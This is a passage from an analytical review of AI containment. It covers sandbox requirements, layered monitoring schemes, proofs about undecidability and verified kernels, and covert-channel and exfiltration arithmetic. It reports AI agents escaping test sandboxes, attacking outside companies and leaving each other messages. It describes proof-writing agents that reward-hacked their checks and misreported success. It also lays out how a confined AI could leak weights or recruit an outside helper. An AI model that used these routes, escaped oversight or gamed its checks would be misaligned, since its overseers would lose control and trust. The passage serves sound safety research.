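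Babcock and colleagues set six requirements for a container. It must have no unintended channels in or out, including radio interference and deleted files that the AI could still read on a disk. The AI must not control its own log files, or it could choose what developers see. It must be unable to remove the tripwires or inspect them in detail. Developers must be able to repeat a run exactly to study suspicious behaviour, and they must be able to restore the hardware to a clean state after each test. Experiments that run at the same time must not be able to communicate.

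Known attacks show why the less obvious requirements matter. *The AGI Containment Problem*, a set of slides from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, describes malware that survives a restart by staying on the graphics chip, and malware that hides in a hard disk's controller. The slides also list flaws in terminal programs that let text run commands when it was displayed, so a developer could in principle release an AI by printing its answer on the screen. OpenAI's agents violated the last requirement in 2026 when they left each other messages.

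No software available in 2016 met all six requirements, but Babcock and colleagues thought engineers could build a container that did, mostly from existing techniques. Such a container would let researchers test AIs that approach human ability. In their later paper, they add that even light containment is useful to a laboratory that doesn't yet have a dangerous AI, because the containment has to hold only until the staff notice they have made a breakthrough. But they warn that a researcher may disable an important safeguard to get around an inconvenience.

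### Many layers and few runs

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) combines more than fifty containment ideas into one scheme modelled on the safety systems of a nuclear power plant. The innermost level is an AI designed to fail safely. The second level limits self-improvement and includes monitors that shut the AI down, the third isolates it from the outside world, and the last consists of emergency measures against an AI that has escaped. Turchin expects the scheme to fail against a superintelligence, so its purpose is to stop an AI of roughly human ability from becoming one.

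The monitors look for what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, when an apparently cooperative AI starts to work against its owners. Turchin reasons that an AI cannot hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so that decision may be briefly visible. He would copy the AI's thoughts to a secure remote log, have a simpler AI scan them, and set out decoys such as a fake copy of the source code. In 2021 he noted that AIs had no readable stream of thought. Current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, but it may not show everything that influences their actions.

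Turchin argues for using several layers of containment because, if they fail independently, their chances of failure multiply. Four layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in 10,000 times. Even thirty poor measures that each fail 90% of the time would all fail together only 4.2% of the time. He also wants to use a powerful AI rarely. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error, there is a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one. One way to use the AI less is to ask it once for the code of a narrow program that searches for drugs, and then run that program for each search.

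The two calculations are hard to reconcile. If the 4.2% applied to each escape attempt, the AI would have an even chance of getting out after about 16 attempts. Lowering the 4.2% to 1 in 10,000 would take 88 measures that each fail 90% of the time.

The layers may not be independent either. Turchin cites Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying many small probabilities, and suggests that one reason for it is that an agent capable enough to pass one stage may be able to pass or bypass them all. If there is a 10% chance that the AI is that capable, the thirty measures together have about a 14% chance of failing, and adding more measures could not bring this below 10%.

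This is why Turchin also wants to limit the AI's ability. He proposes a threshold for safe operation, like the level at which a reactor runs steadily without exploding. He suggests that an AI equal to about ten people working together might be useful and still safe, while one above the level of a thousand people could break most of his defences. He calls the first figure an intuitive bet, and nobody knows how to measure an AI on this scale. Current models are especially hard to place because their abilities are uneven. Turchin also admits that the full scheme could cost billions of dollars and that it suits a single program on one computer better than an AI spread over many. He accepts that any cage would eventually fail if millions of AIs ran for years.

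### Whether a delay is worth having

Bostrom divides the ways of controlling a superintelligence into capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. Capability control includes boxing, tripwires, deliberately stunting the AI and giving it incentives to behave. According to *AI capability control*, Bostrom considers these methods at best a supplement to giving the AI aims compatible with human survival. A discussion of his book at IEET, a technology think tank, adds that people would have to apply either kind of control before the AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it might be too powerful to stop. *Option control* accepts that some control over motives will probably be necessary, but argues that limiting an AI's options remains very important even for a superintelligence.

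Almost everyone in this debate therefore agrees that a cage can only delay an escape, but they disagree about how useful the delay would be. If the risk of escape is again an independent 0.1% a day, a cage has a 69% chance of lasting a year and less than a 0.1% chance of lasting twenty. Such a cage would be well worth building if researchers could learn within a year how to give an AI the right aims, but it would almost certainly fail first if they needed twenty. Yudkowsky doubts that researchers will learn this in time.

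Defenders compare an imperfect cage with no cage at all. Chalmers thought that confining an AI to a simulated world was almost certainly safer than giving it a body in ours, even though he expected a superintelligence to escape. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly argues that slowing AI development can make a significant difference even if it succeeds only temporarily. An imperfect cage is better than none as long as developers would have built the same AI anyway. But Turchin worries that a cage that looks safe could encourage them to run more dangerous experiments than they otherwise would. He also fears that careful containment would give less careful projects an advantage.

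The value of a delay also depends on how much researchers can learn from a confined AI. Babcock and colleagues expect an AI that knows it is being tested to try to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested. A good container would keep the AI from falsifying the logs, but the AI could still behave well only until its release. Yudkowsky also doubts that methods that work on a weak AI will work on a much stronger one. Time with a confined AI would be more valuable if researchers could check its aims without relying on its behaviour, or if it could help them with work whose results they can verify.

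## The case that escape is an ordinary problem of engineering and institutions

In both positions described so far, AI is pictured as a single mind, far more capable than its guards, that is trying to escape. Holders of the third position doubt that this picture fits AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stated this position most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They see AI as a powerful tool, like electricity and the internet, that people can and should keep under control. They expect it to become far more advanced than it is today, but they think "superintelligence", as people usually conceive of it, is an incoherent idea.

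### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate should be about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools give them the power to alter the planet's climate. AI is one of the tools that add to human power, so Narayanan and Kapoor compare an advanced AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more intelligent. They grant that machines far outperform people at chess, where speed of calculation is decisive. But few real tasks depend so heavily on speed, and for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and keep control of the whole.

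On this account, an AI's capabilities must bring it power before people can lose control of it. An AI may know how to run a bank, but it can't run one until somebody gives it accounts and the authority to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable AIs from gaining power. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can do this, so they try to give the AI the right aims. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. In *The AI Trilemma*, a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, a speaker described a similar argument about how hard it is to put a model to use in armies, governments and companies.

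The argument is weakest for computer systems. An AI may be capable enough to steal a password that nobody gave it, and so gain access. The barriers around a confined AI are largely computer systems, so containment depends on the area where intelligence most easily turns into power. The comparison with AI-assisted people also assumes that their AI is on their side.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. A lasting AI lead over the best teams of forecasters would count against this. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests, which bears directly on whether an AI could talk a gatekeeper into letting it out. They discount most existing tests of persuasion because the subjects had little or nothing to lose by being persuaded.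 In one test, the subjects gave up a £20 bonus to charity. An AI that regularly talked trained staff into doing something that would get them fired would be much stronger evidence against the prediction.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, objected that there was no evolutionary pressure for people to reach the limit of what is possible in forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they meant trained teams with modern tools, not the unaided brain. They argued that vast amounts of calculation don't improve forecasting as they do chess, so such teams can already forecast almost as well as the available data allow.

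### Many barriers instead of one cage

Narayanan and Kapoor want to control AI much as engineers control other hazardous systems. Their essay lists audits before an AI goes into use, monitoring while it runs, and circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Operators would give each AI only the access its task requires, and design systems so that people can undo its actions. Simpler, more reliable AIs could oversee more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want to rely on the AI having good aims. They also don't want a person to approve every action, because that person tends to start approving actions without checking them.

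They put the main defences outside the AI, in better-protected infrastructure, filters for malicious email, and checks on people who order materials that could go into a biological weapon. These measures also work against criminals, so they are worth paying for even if no AI ever escapes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies another tool of ordinary safety engineering. Its method treats people, organisations and machines as one control structure, and helps those responsible for an AI find what could cause them to lose control of it.

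If escape is an ordinary engineering problem, escapes should usually be traceable to ordinary barriers that were missing or badly set up. Much of what happened in 2026 fits this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reported that researchers found the July attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), believed that a freely downloadable model from 2025 could have done the same in most networks if given the right hacking tools. According to TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*, models from Anthropic and Meta also attacked outside companies during tests that summer, after their test environments had been left connected to the internet. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, relates that the neuroscientist Anil Seth criticised a popular account that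 described the OpenAI agents as "secret AI civilizations", and thought the incident underlined the need for much better testing and sandboxing.

These cases are good evidence that companies could have prevented the escapes of 2026 by known means, but they are weak evidence about containing a superintelligence. Many ordinary barriers, like Turchin's thirty measures, might all fail together against one.

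### The standard of a nuclear plant

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, audited high-risk systems, such as those inside nuclear plants, before auditing security at dozens of technology companies. In July 2026 she said in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". She said OpenAI's test environment was not truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software packages. Nuclear plants often use an air gap instead, and she found their idea of safety very different from that of big technology companies.

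Her comparison answers a complaint by an OpenAI employee, who told Booth that nobody can patch everything a creative AI might do. That is a good reason not to rely on patching. Removing a connection blocks access to every flaw an AI could have reached through it, including those nobody has found. Agents that need software packages could use a copy that staff had checked and carried across the gap. This requires no new science, though it would be slower and less convenient.

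If Khlaaf is right, agents like those of July 2026 should not be able to reach the internet from a properly air-gapped site. Another escape from a software sandbox would only confirm what she said about sandboxes. An AI escaping from a facility built to nuclear standards would be evidence against her argument, but no such case is known.

The comparison has limits because a nuclear plant's control software does not search for a way out. The plant's safety record is therefore weak evidence of how well a barrier would hold against an intelligent system that does. An air gap also doesn't stop people from carrying an AI's answers out of the building and acting on them, the problem Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with Alice. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit that campaigns on advanced AI, told Booth that companies should build stronger containment but that people must also prepare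 for a world in which even best practice is not good enough.

A more immediate objection is that AI companies do not apply the stricter standard. Booth found no laws on the security of AI systems that companies run internally. The employee said OpenAI carefully monitored agents on its coding platform but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. New laws in California and New York require large AI companies to disclose a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. California's law therefore did not require OpenAI to report the July attack, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out.

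In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also used a nuclear comparison to explain why they did not expect countries to compete by neglecting safety. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants, whose accidents mostly hurt the people nearby and led to a strong backlash. An AI escape fits this pattern badly, since OpenAI's mistakes led to a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. Their analysis also excludes military AI, so it gives little guidance on how an escape would affect the military balance.

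### What changed in 2026

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without first giving it the right aims did not "even seem particularly hard" and needed no scientific breakthroughs. They are less confident now. In a keynote he published in July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan said their framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AIs develop more capable AIs. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it.

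Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) went further that September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They still think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they say securing AI agents is not a solved problem, and people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in better methods. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model.

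This last admission weakens their 2025 argument that an AI would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, they reasoned, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. This testing protects people only if the tests are safe, and OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test.

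Their main conclusion has not changed. They expect an extra dollar to do more good if companies spend it on control than on shaping the AI's aims. They want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies organise their safety work. In October, Narayanan defended the general view again in The Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

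They also think the 2026 incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. They point out that the behaviour of rogue agents became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. If the hypothesis is right, increasingly serious incidents should precede any catastrophic one, with time to respond in between. A catastrophe without warning would refute the hypothesis, but too late for anyone to prepare. The evidence is also somewhat biased, because an agent that hid its tracks well would not appear in the record.

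### Defenders with comparable AI

The hypothesis matters for containment because, if AI improves in many steps, defenders will have time to prepare. When a dangerous new system appears, they will already be using its predecessors to search software for flaws and watch networks for intruders. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that powerful AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can probe their own systems and repair them first. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this use of trustworthy AI an "AI wrapper". Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that AI will give attackers opportunities in the short term but defenders an advantage in the long term.

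If this view is right, well-defended organisations should detect and stop each new model's attacks about as well as the previous model's, or better. The view would be wrong if new models kept breaking through defences that the previous generation of AI had checked and was guarding.

AI also improves unevenly. An AI can become an expert hacker while its judgment stays poor, and that may expose it early, as happened to OpenAI's agents. But uneven progress can also bring a sudden jump in the skill that defenders most need to match. Kapoor and Narayanan say they underplayed this and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now think it plausible that better agents will shift the balance towards attackers, and they call for urgent action to help defenders.

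Access to good AI is also unequal. *The dual use gap* accepts that AI may protect the richest and most competent institutions, but asks who will protect a three-person start-up or a lone software maintainer. An attacker can use the same methods against many weak targets, while a defence has to work in each system. An escaped AI looking for computers to run on would not need to attack the best-defended ones. Even a capable defender may be unable to use the AI it has. Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace told TechRadar that Hugging Face reportedly had to turn to a Chinese open-weight model during its investigation because commercial models refused to process real attack material.

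Even steady progress can leave defenders behind if it is fast. Suppose defenders put each generation of AI to work six months after it first runs in a laboratory, and that capability, on some suitable scale, doubles at regular intervals. The newest AI is then 2^(6/d) times as capable as the defenders' AI, where d is the doubling time in months. That is 1.4 times as capable with a doubling time of a year, 4 times with three months, and 64 times with one month. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody knows how large a gap a good defence could tolerate, but they show that the argument holds only if progress is slow compared with the time defenders take to adopt new tools.

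Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from November, Christiano gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The researcher Ege Erdil expects it to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave more than 50%. Even on Erdil's estimate, there is about a one in five chance that institutions have little more than two years to adopt the precautions that Khlaaf, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

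## Whether a cage can be proved secure

Yampolskiy cites a proof that containment is impossible, while engineers who disagree with him can point to proofs that particular software barriers hold. All of these proofs are correct, and they do not contradict each other. His concerns whether anyone can predict what an arbitrary program will do, which engineers do not need to know to prove what a particular barrier lets through.

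The proof Yampolskiy cites is in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues. The proof is short enough to check line by line.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts to a hundred, and others run for ever, such as one that counts upwards without limit. It is often hard to tell which a program will do. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false, so predicting whether it stops means settling the conjecture.

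The halting problem is to find one method that can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Suppose there were a program, Halt(T, I), that always reported correctly whether program T finishes on input I. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which reads the code of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program would finish when run on its own code. If Halt reports that it would, Contrary loops for ever. Otherwise, Contrary stops.

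When Contrary runs on its own code, it loops for ever if Halt reports that it will finish, and finishes if Halt reports that it will loop. Halt is wrong either way, so no version of Halt can always be right.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, which may be as complex as the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. Their method of containment needs two functions. Harm(R, D) returns true if running R on D would harm people, and false otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm and lets R run only if the result is false. Anyone who had Harm could write Control in a few lines, so the method works only if Harm can be written.

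The proof constructs a program called HaltHarm(T, I). It runs an arbitrary program T on input I, and then runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time. T cannot hurt anybody by itself, because it only calculates, in isolation from the world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T finishes. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful routine and nobody gets hurt. This gives the central line of the proof:

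Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T finishes on I.

Anyone who had Harm could thus solve the halting problem for every program and every input. Turing proved that nobody can, so Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program a computer can run, that its input can include any input to such a program, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms people. It follows that no single algorithm can compute Control in every case, so they call containment "incomputable".

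"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" also applies Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends Turing's result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Displaying superintelligence is such a property, so no general procedure can recognise a superintelligence, and the paper warns that people may not know when one has arrived. The lack of a general procedure matters less than it seems to, because people saw without one that computers had overtaken them at chess. The practical danger is that an AI might hide its abilities during tests, which the theorem does not address.

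The paper's 2021 journal version makes a weaker claim than its 2016 preprint. The preprint's abstract called "such containment" impossible in principle, and the journal version changed this to "total containment". The journal version also says that approximate solutions exist, but that even in the best case people would have to accept some error rate when judging whether a machine is harmful. That rate could be arbitrarily small but not zero.

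### What the theorem leaves open

Operators need to judge only the program they want to contain, not every possible program. This is the core argument of *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Its example is Pythagoras' theorem, which people can prove even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

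The paper's own example, the busy beaver, supports the reply. A busy beaver is a very small program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers, and in 2021 about 40 programs with five internal states had still not been resolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The record holder runs for 47,176,870 steps. With six states, however, the record holder known to Alfonseca and colleagues ran for more than 10^36,534 steps. Even a very small program can be far too hard to analyse in practice, and a model with a trillion weights is vastly larger.

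CSER also disputes the added assumption, since engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Some future design may work that way, but today's agents routinely write and run their own code, so they fit the assumption well apart from limits on memory and time.

Also, the theorem rules out only a checker that always answers and is always right. A cautious checker could clear a program only when it finds a proof that the program is harmless, and refuse everything else. It would refuse HaltHarm immediately because the code calls HarmHumans. If T runs forever, this refusal is a mistake, but the only consequence is that nobody gets to use a harmless program. The positive error rate in the journal version could therefore consist entirely of harmless programs being refused.

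*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ways to use this freedom. Developers can build an AI entirely from components with a proven property, joined by operations that preserve it. Or they can place a filter after the AI that tests each output and substitutes a harmless default for any that fails. The filter works for any AI that is certain to finish its calculation, but it needs a test that correctly separates good outputs from bad ones. Melo and colleagues accept that writing this test is the main difficulty.

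Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, but real computers are finite, so an inspector could in principle follow one through all its possible states. This is hopeless in practice because a machine with one million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with 301,030 digits. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2^80 as a manageable limit. Time limits help more, since anyone can find out whether a program stops within an hour by running it for an hour in isolation. But finding out whether its output would harm people also requires predicting what people will do with it, which is hard for reasons unrelated to halting.

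Security is harder to prove if the AI can rewrite itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people can in principle verify a single fixed, finite machine, but proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it next changes itself. This result, too, is about arbitrary changes. Operators could freeze the AI's weights and reject any new version they can't verify, but the AI could then improve only as fast as they could check it. Gumbau Mezquita argues that some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable because every method of containment gives up some of the AI's generality, the speed of checking or the exactness of the guarantee.

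The theorem's most important limit is its definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy must separate harmful actions from harmless ones without error. A cage that blocks every effect does not need to predict anything, and an inspector can check that a computer has no network card without knowing what its programs will do. The proof itself depends on such a cage, because it assumes that T is harmless while running in isolation.

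The theorem still rules out an automatic censor that lets through every harmless output of a general-purpose AI, blocks every harmful one and always reaches a decision. This limit matters most when the output is itself a program, because the theorem then applies to it directly. Operators can avoid the problem by requiring the AI to attach a proof of safety to any program it hands over. Such a proof can always be checked in finite time, although people still have to define "safe" mathematically.

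### What a verified kernel guarantees

Alfonseca and colleagues considered formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as specified, but dismissed it for superintelligence because it works only for restricted classes of programs. However, operators most need to verify the program that forms the barrier, and they can keep that program small.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel whose first full proof dates from 2009. A kernel is the core of an operating system, the part that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Heiser's *seL4* (2026) compares the kernel's 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code with the tens of millions in mainstream operating systems, which therefore have thousands of faults. The kernel leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to separate programs. It gives each program a set of tokens, called capabilities, and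 a program can use a piece of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a token for it.

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's code does what its specification describes. Later proofs built on this result, showing that the machine code matches the source code and that the specification has three security properties. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without permission, availability means that it cannot take resources that belong to another program, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn another program's information without permission. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, the type found in most phones.

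These theorems cover every program that could run on the kernel, including any that a superintelligence might write, whereas a test covers only the attacks somebody thought to try. Yudkowsky argues that builders cannot block attacks they cannot conceive. His argument does not apply to what the proof covers, because the proof does not depend on a list of attacks, but it still applies to everything the proof leaves out.

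The seL4 project reports no functional defects in the verified code since 2009, but it does report small defects in every class of unverified code, such as the code that starts the system. The US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers at a 2021 conference to try to take over a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser writes that none succeeded.

Engineers have begun to use such kernels for AI. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) puts each agent and each tool in its own compartment, on the principle that "what limits them should not depend on what they decide". The share of successful attacks fell from 48% to 7% on AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent reads. The kernel stopped most attacks even when the attacker controlled the agent's code. Verified isolation has also reached the commercial cloud, where many AI sandboxes run. In June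 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made its Nitro Isolation Engine available on all computers with its Graviton5 processors. According to *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026), a tutorial at the PLDI conference, the engine's developers proved that it functions correctly and keeps customers' virtual machines apart.

However, a kernel enforces whatever permissions its operators set. A verified kernel would still have let OpenAI's agents connect to the package service, because the company had allowed that connection. Only a proof about the service itself could have ruled out the flaw the agents exploited.

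### What the proofs take for granted

A proof about a computer relies on a description of the computer, which can be wrong. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume that the hardware, about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. They also assume that devices with direct access to memory are either absent or well behaved.

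This last assumption is awkward for AI, because graphics processors and fast network cards have such access. Operators can restrict it with additional hardware, but that hardware must also work correctly. The proofs also cover only a single processor core, although researchers are extending them. For now, a verified kernel suits the machine that runs an agent's commands much better than the large cluster that holds its weights.

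A well-known failure of a hardware assumption came to light in January 2018, when researchers disclosed two flaws, Meltdown and Spectre. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. After a wrong guess, the processor discards the results, but the early work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Another program can detect these traces because cached data arrives sooner. Meltdown, which affected mainly Intel processors, let a program read the kernel's memory before the processor enforced the rule against it. Spectre, which affected nearly all modern processors, made other programs leak their own data through such traces.

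Meltdown and Spectre left the theorems true, because the theorems assume that the hardware matches its description. The affected processors did not match theirs, so a program could read data that even a flawless kernel had closed to it. Some processors had had the weakness since the 1990s. Their designers knew about caches and about running instructions ahead on a guess, but had overlooked what the two could do in combination. The flaws let a program read data but not change it, though a program that reads a password may soon be able to use it to change data as well.

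Other hardware faults do change data. In an attack called Rowhammer, very frequent use of one part of a memory chip alters the contents of neighbouring parts. Heiser writes that nothing can be guaranteed if the hardware fails in this way.

The chip flaws of 2018 are the best real example of the unforeseen attacks Yudkowsky describes, and since human researchers found them, a superintelligence could presumably find more. But the flaws needed no unknown physics, and anyone who examined the chip closely enough could see the effect. Simpler chips, or proofs that extend down to the chip's design, could therefore remove flaws of this kind. seL4 states that a proof will always rest on some assumption about the physical world, which people have to test by other means.

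### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, few organisations had the resources for this kind of proof. The first proof of seL4 took 11 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, for 8,500 lines of code. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work.

AI has sharply reduced the work that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the scale of the work. Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents wrote more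 than three million lines of proof to verify the core encryption of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions.

AI can also write proofs that specialists find hard. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, in the core of Iris, a framework for verifying programs that do several things at once. A single lemma can take an expert hours or days, and earlier systems had proved only 12% to 48% of the mostly easier theorems they attempted. Experts had already published proofs of the Iris lemmas, so the model may have seen some of them in training. But it also attempted 72 lemmas that nobody had yet translated into another proof language, and proved them all.

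*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the clearest figures for the labour saved. AI agents wrote and verified a collection of security software while a person supervised them without writing any code or proofs. One encryption scheme took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer who did similar work by hand. Philipp estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less labour than comparable work by hand. At that ratio, the 11 person-years spent on the first proof of seL4 would shrink to between three and seven person-months. This is a loose comparison because it extends a single case to a much stronger kind of proof.

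Making proofs easier to produce does not make it easier to decide what to prove. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, warns on its archival page *The Proof* that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". In one of Philipp's programs, an agent swapped two items in the formula for an encryption key. Every proof succeeded because the specification did not mention the order of these items, and the error appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with standard software. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models.

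Philipp's agents also cheated. When one could not prove some of the required statements, it instructed the proof software to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof instead. This reward hacking happened while the agent was building security software. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) therefore treats AI agents as adversaries that earn a reward whenever a proof passes. Its design does not cover attacks on the hardware or the operating system, and it does not rule out an agent deliberately disabling the checking tools.

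Developers may soon ask one AI to build the cage for its successor and prove it secure. A misaligned AI could not get a false proof past a sound checker on a separate machine, but it could leave a gap in the specification and then correctly prove that the cage meets it. People would have to read the specification themselves, which they can do only if it is short. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes the general point that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust.

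### Channels nobody designed

A program can obey every permission and still leak information through Lampson's covert channels, which come in two main kinds. In a storage channel, one program changes something that another can read, such as the amount of free disk space. In a timing channel, one program affects how long another has to wait. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) gives the basic example, in which two programs share a cache. When one uses a certain part of memory, the other's access to the cache slows down, and this delay reveals something about the first program even though neither has read the other's data.

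seL4's confidentiality proof covers the storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels. Researchers have designed a remedy called time protection, in which the kernel prevents one program's activity from affecting the speed of another. The programme of the 2026 seL4 Summit lists its verification as work in progress. Operators have a cruder remedy in the meantime, which is to give the confined AI hardware that it shares with nobody. That removes any program that could listen through the cache, although it does nothing about signals that leave the machine as heat, sound or radio waves.

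The size of a leak matters as much as its existence. Engineers measure a channel by its capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 how to calculate it. Suppose each signal carries one bit, and noise turns it into the wrong bit with probability p. The capacity in bits per signal is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

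Without noise, C is 1. If noise corrupts 10% of the signals, C is 0.53, and if it corrupts 40%, C is 0.03. C reaches zero only at 50%, when the signals received are unrelated to those sent. A sender who manages ten signals a second could therefore get 5.3 bits a second through 10% noise and 0.3 through 40% noise. Noise below 50% slows a leak but doesn't stop it, because the sender can repeat the message in a suitable code. Operators can do better by removing the variation that carries the signal, for example by releasing all outputs at fixed times.

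### Sixty-three years or three seconds

Suppose a confined AI has two terabytes of weights and has found a channel that carries one kilobyte a second. To send out a copy of itself, it needs

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000 bytes per second = 2,000,000,000 seconds, or about 63 years.

A page of text, at roughly three kilobytes, takes three seconds.

| Rate of the leak | Page of text (3 kilobytes) | Small program (1 megabyte) | Weights (2 terabytes) |
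|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 6 hours 40 minutes | 93 days | 507,000 years |
| 1 kilobyte per second | 3 seconds | 17 minutes | 63 years |
| 1 megabyte per second | less than 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 23 days |
| 1 gigabyte per second | almost no time | almost no time | 33 minutes |

The table suggests that operators can defend against theft of the weights without proving anything about the AI. If they limit how much data can leave the building, theft by any route becomes very slow, and they have time to notice it. But it could take much less than the 63 years in the table. If the AI could compress its weights to a quarter of their size, the time would fall to 16 years, and using a hundred such channels at once would cut it further, to 58 days. A limit is also hard to set for a model that serves the public. If a million users each receive ten kilobytes of text a day, the model's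 ordinary output equals the size of its weights after 200 days. A model that answers a few researchers in a closed building produces so little text that a strict limit would barely affect their work.

Any practical limit on data would still let a single page out. A page can hold a password, a short piece of code or directions for a person or another AI outside. A helper who follows the directions might open a much faster connection, and the 63-year figure would then no longer apply. From that point, the danger depends far less on the capacity of the original leak than on what the helper is able and willing to do.

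A covert channel also needs a receiver who knows that it exists and how to decode it. Unlike Lampson's service, a confined AI may have no accomplice outside. It could then vary the timing of its replies for years without anyone noticing a message. It would first have to recruit someone, and its ordinary answers would be better for that than any hidden channel because people already read them.

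## Whether gatekeepers can be talked round

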